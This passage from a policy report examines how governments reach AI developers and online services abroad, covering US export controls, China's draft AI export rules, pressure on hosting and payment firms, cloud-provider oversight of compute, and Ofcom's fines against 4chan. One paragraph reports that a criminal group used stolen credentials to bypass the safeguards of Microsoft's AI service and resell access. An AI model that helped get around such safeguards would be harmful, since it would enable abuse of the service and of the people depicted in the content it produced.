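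The June order took effect far faster than anything the EU has done about AI. It worked because Anthropic's managers and offices are in the United States and the company controls access to its models. A similar order to Alibaba would probably have achieved nothing. The order also affected customers in other countries, whose governments had no part in the decision. The 19 days show how much power a government has over developers at home, but not that withdrawing the models made anyone safer.

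The United States can also reach foreign companies through the technology they use. Its "foreign direct product" rule extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American tools or software. In 2020 the rule led TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to stop supplying the Chinese company Huawei. Losing access to American equipment would have hurt TSMC far more than losing Huawei as a customer.

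Chip controls can limit how large a model a developer trains, but they don't require testing or prevent misuse. Some Chinese developers have rented chips abroad instead. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken American leverage later.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

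The draft would do little about current misuse, since a scammer abroad could still use a Chinese chatbot online or run a model that is already public. It could matter more for future open-weight models. The US and the EU cannot easily stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing a model, but the Chinese government can, and the draft would give it a clearer legal basis for doing so. It may not use that power to protect foreigners, however, because export controls usually serve the exporting country's own security and industry.

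### Pressure on hosts, payment firms and app stores

A government that can't reach a seller may be able to reach an intermediary. In July 2025, Indicator examined 85 nudification websites and found that 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare and 54 had let people sign in with a Google account. American and European authorities could pressure all three companies without knowing who owned any of the sites.

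Intermediaries have acted against AI misuse several times, usually without a court order. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, closed permanently in May 2025, after police in several countries had not managed to shut it down. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had withdrawn and data had been lost.

The same month, Civitai, a site where people share open-weight image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Payment companies had been pressing it to tighten its rules, but its card processor stopped serving it despite the ban. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. The ban made the models harder to find for a while, but anyone who had already downloaded one could upload it again.

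A company that hosts an AI model can do more because it sees how people use the model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, bypass the safeguards and sell access. Users had made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft could cancel the stolen credentials and improve its safeguards without waiting for arrests in any of those places.

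Intermediaries may also earn money from the services they are supposed to police. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind the nudification app CrushAI in Hong Kong, where the company was registered, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had removed its advertisements before, but the company kept getting around the checks. Earlier that year, Mantzarlis had found that about 90% of visits to the app's websites came from Meta's own platforms.

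Companies that police content make mistakes. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google wouldn't restore the account. In July 2025 the video game shop itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search results after payment companies raised concerns, although many of the games broke no law.

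Even an accurate filter can make many mistakes when abuse is rare. Suppose a host checks 10 million images, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its filter catches 99% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 990 abusive images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags will be wrong. A host that fears a large fine has good reason to delete everything flagged, because a wrongly accused user can rarely do the host much harm. Human review and a working right of appeal would reduce the damage, but they cost money and delay the removal of real abuse.

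### Cloud providers and frontier developers

Frontier developers need so much computing power that many rely on large cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these providers much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Providers would check who their customers are, keep records of large computing jobs, verify some of what customers tell regulators, and refuse service to developers that break the rules.

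Cloud providers already have much of the necessary information, because they measure each customer's computing use for billing. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, without reading the customer's data. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, a provider couldn't currently confirm which data the customer used or whether a safety test was run. A developer could therefore report a test that never happened, and its cloud provider might have no way of knowing.

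Under a 2023 executive order, the United States began planning to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues say their plan would depend on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to places with less oversight. The plan is therefore partly a shared minimum standard, although a single country could start it. Another problem is that some cloud providers train frontier models themselves, and others have close ties to a developer. Google would have to report on its own AI division, and Amazon on Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars. The plan also isn't designed to catch nudification sites, which use far too little computing power to stand out.

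### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites that British people use, if the sites meet certain conditions. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's enforcement director, defended this by saying that companies may not sell unsafe toys to British children "wherever they're based". But customs officers can seize a box of toys at the port, while a foreign website reaches British users without inspection, and blocking it requires a court order to internet providers.

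4chan, an American discussion board known for extreme content, has tested the Act's reach. It has over 20 million monthly visitors, about 1.4 million of them in Britain, according to the law firm Katten. In April 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content, which it didn't provide. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), records a £20,000 fine that October. In March 2026 Ofcom fined the site another £520,000, mostly because it lacked age checks to keep children away from pornography. Daily penalties could have added as much as £48,000 by June.

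4chan could have avoided further trouble by blocking British visitors, who make up about 7% of its audience. Instead, it and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because foreign government bodies are generally immune from such lawsuits. He wrote that the companies were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. He didn't decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

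The judge did suggest that Ofcom would struggle. 4chan says it has no staff or equipment outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to enforce any judgment. The judge noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and don't have to enforce foreign penalties. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats these remarks as settling the matter. They don't bind a later court, but Ofcom has little reason to expect a better result.

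The dispute is part of a larger problem with unpaid fines. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths said most of the small services Ofcom had pursued were overseas, and some had deliberately registered in places where the authorities ask for little information about owners. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quoted evidence that four of the nine providers that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing.

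Ofcom has achieved more than its unpaid fines suggest, because a site may obey without paying. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 and announced that the provider's site now had age checks. Even Byrne, who represents the sites fighting Ofcom, says that only four of the roughly 200 American platforms Ofcom contacted refused to comply. Others may have quietly ignored Ofcom, so his count probably overstates cooperation, but it suggests that 4chan's open defiance is unusual.

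### What blocking a country can't do

Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertising companies or internet providers stop serving a site, but only while the site is breaking the rules. A site that blocks British visitors is no longer breaking them, so Ofcom can't get an order just because the site won't pay its fine, even though the site could reopen to Britain the next day. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom obtain orders against such sites in advance and making orders extend automatically to copies at new addresses. These powers would speed up enforcement, but would also put more pressure on courts to approve blocks before anyone has proved a violation.

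In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind the nudification site Undress.cc £50,000 for lacking age checks. By then the site had blocked British visitors. This made it harder for British teenagers to use the site but didn't protect them from users abroad. X's country-by-country limits on Grok had the same gap.

Foreign open-weight models are harder still to keep out. The AI Act applies when a Chinese developer releases such a model in Europe, and its strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Slaughter and May note that the Commission's guidelines don't count the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total. A capable model could therefore fall below the threshold, although the Commission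 can still designate it as posing systemic risk.

If the Commission ordered the Chinese developer to withdraw its model, the company might comply to protect its other European business. A company with no other business in Europe could ignore the order. European authorities could still press Hugging Face to remove the model, and they could stop European companies from selling services built on it. But they couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded, or prevent someone in Brazil from using one to defraud a pensioner in Lyon.

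### Resistance from other governments

Governments can resist foreign rules by making them harder to enforce or by punishing the people behind them. Two bills pending in Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders restricting their speech. According to Tsai, both would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in the 4chan case. An American company that won such a lawsuit would still have trouble collecting damages from Ofcom, because Ofcom probably has little property in the United States and British courts would be reluctant to help.

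The Trump administration has already acted without a new law. In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy British or European rules. A company that applies a European rule worldwide to save money could therefore face an American case, which discourages the Brussels effect. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

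A law against obeying foreign rules doesn't always work. Since 1996 the EU has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and in 2018 it extended the ban to renewed sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project that year, because it depended on American banks and investors. Companies caught between two governments tend to obey the one that can hurt them more. For an American AI developer, that will usually be the US government, even if the developer earns a lot in Europe.

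### Who can challenge the powerful jurisdiction?

Companies can usually challenge a regulator in the courts of its jurisdiction. An AI developer can appeal a Commission fine to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. In Britain, Meta and TikTok tried to overturn Ofcom's demands for safety data about past periods, but the High Court upheld the demands in October 2026 (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*). Meta has also argued in court that Ofcom gave itself the power to impose excessive fines (Law360, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*).

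These challenges mostly protect companies with good lawyers. A writer in India whose AI-assisted text carries a watermark because of EU law can't vote in European elections and probably has no case in a European court. The writer's government could complain to the EU, but the EU doesn't have to act. Antigua won its trade case against the United States over online gambling and still got almost nothing.

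American export controls are even harder to challenge. Congress has exempted most decisions under them from the usual court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. The information needed to judge a decision may also be secret. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release details of its arrangement for examining new AI models, according to the technology news site The Information. Anthropic's customers abroad were even less likely to find out whether the June order was justified.

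A powerful jurisdiction can also reverse its policy. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. In July it decided to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from them. By December President Trump was ready to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200. A country that relied on American chip controls to slow the spread of dangerous models would have had to rethink its plans several times in one year.

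California's reach also depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. The EU is more predictable, but it has postponed its high-risk rules, which also delays any benefit to countries that hoped to gain from them. In those that have no law of their own on AI in hiring, job applicants will have to wait until at least December 2027 to see whether the EU rules improve the software that screens them.
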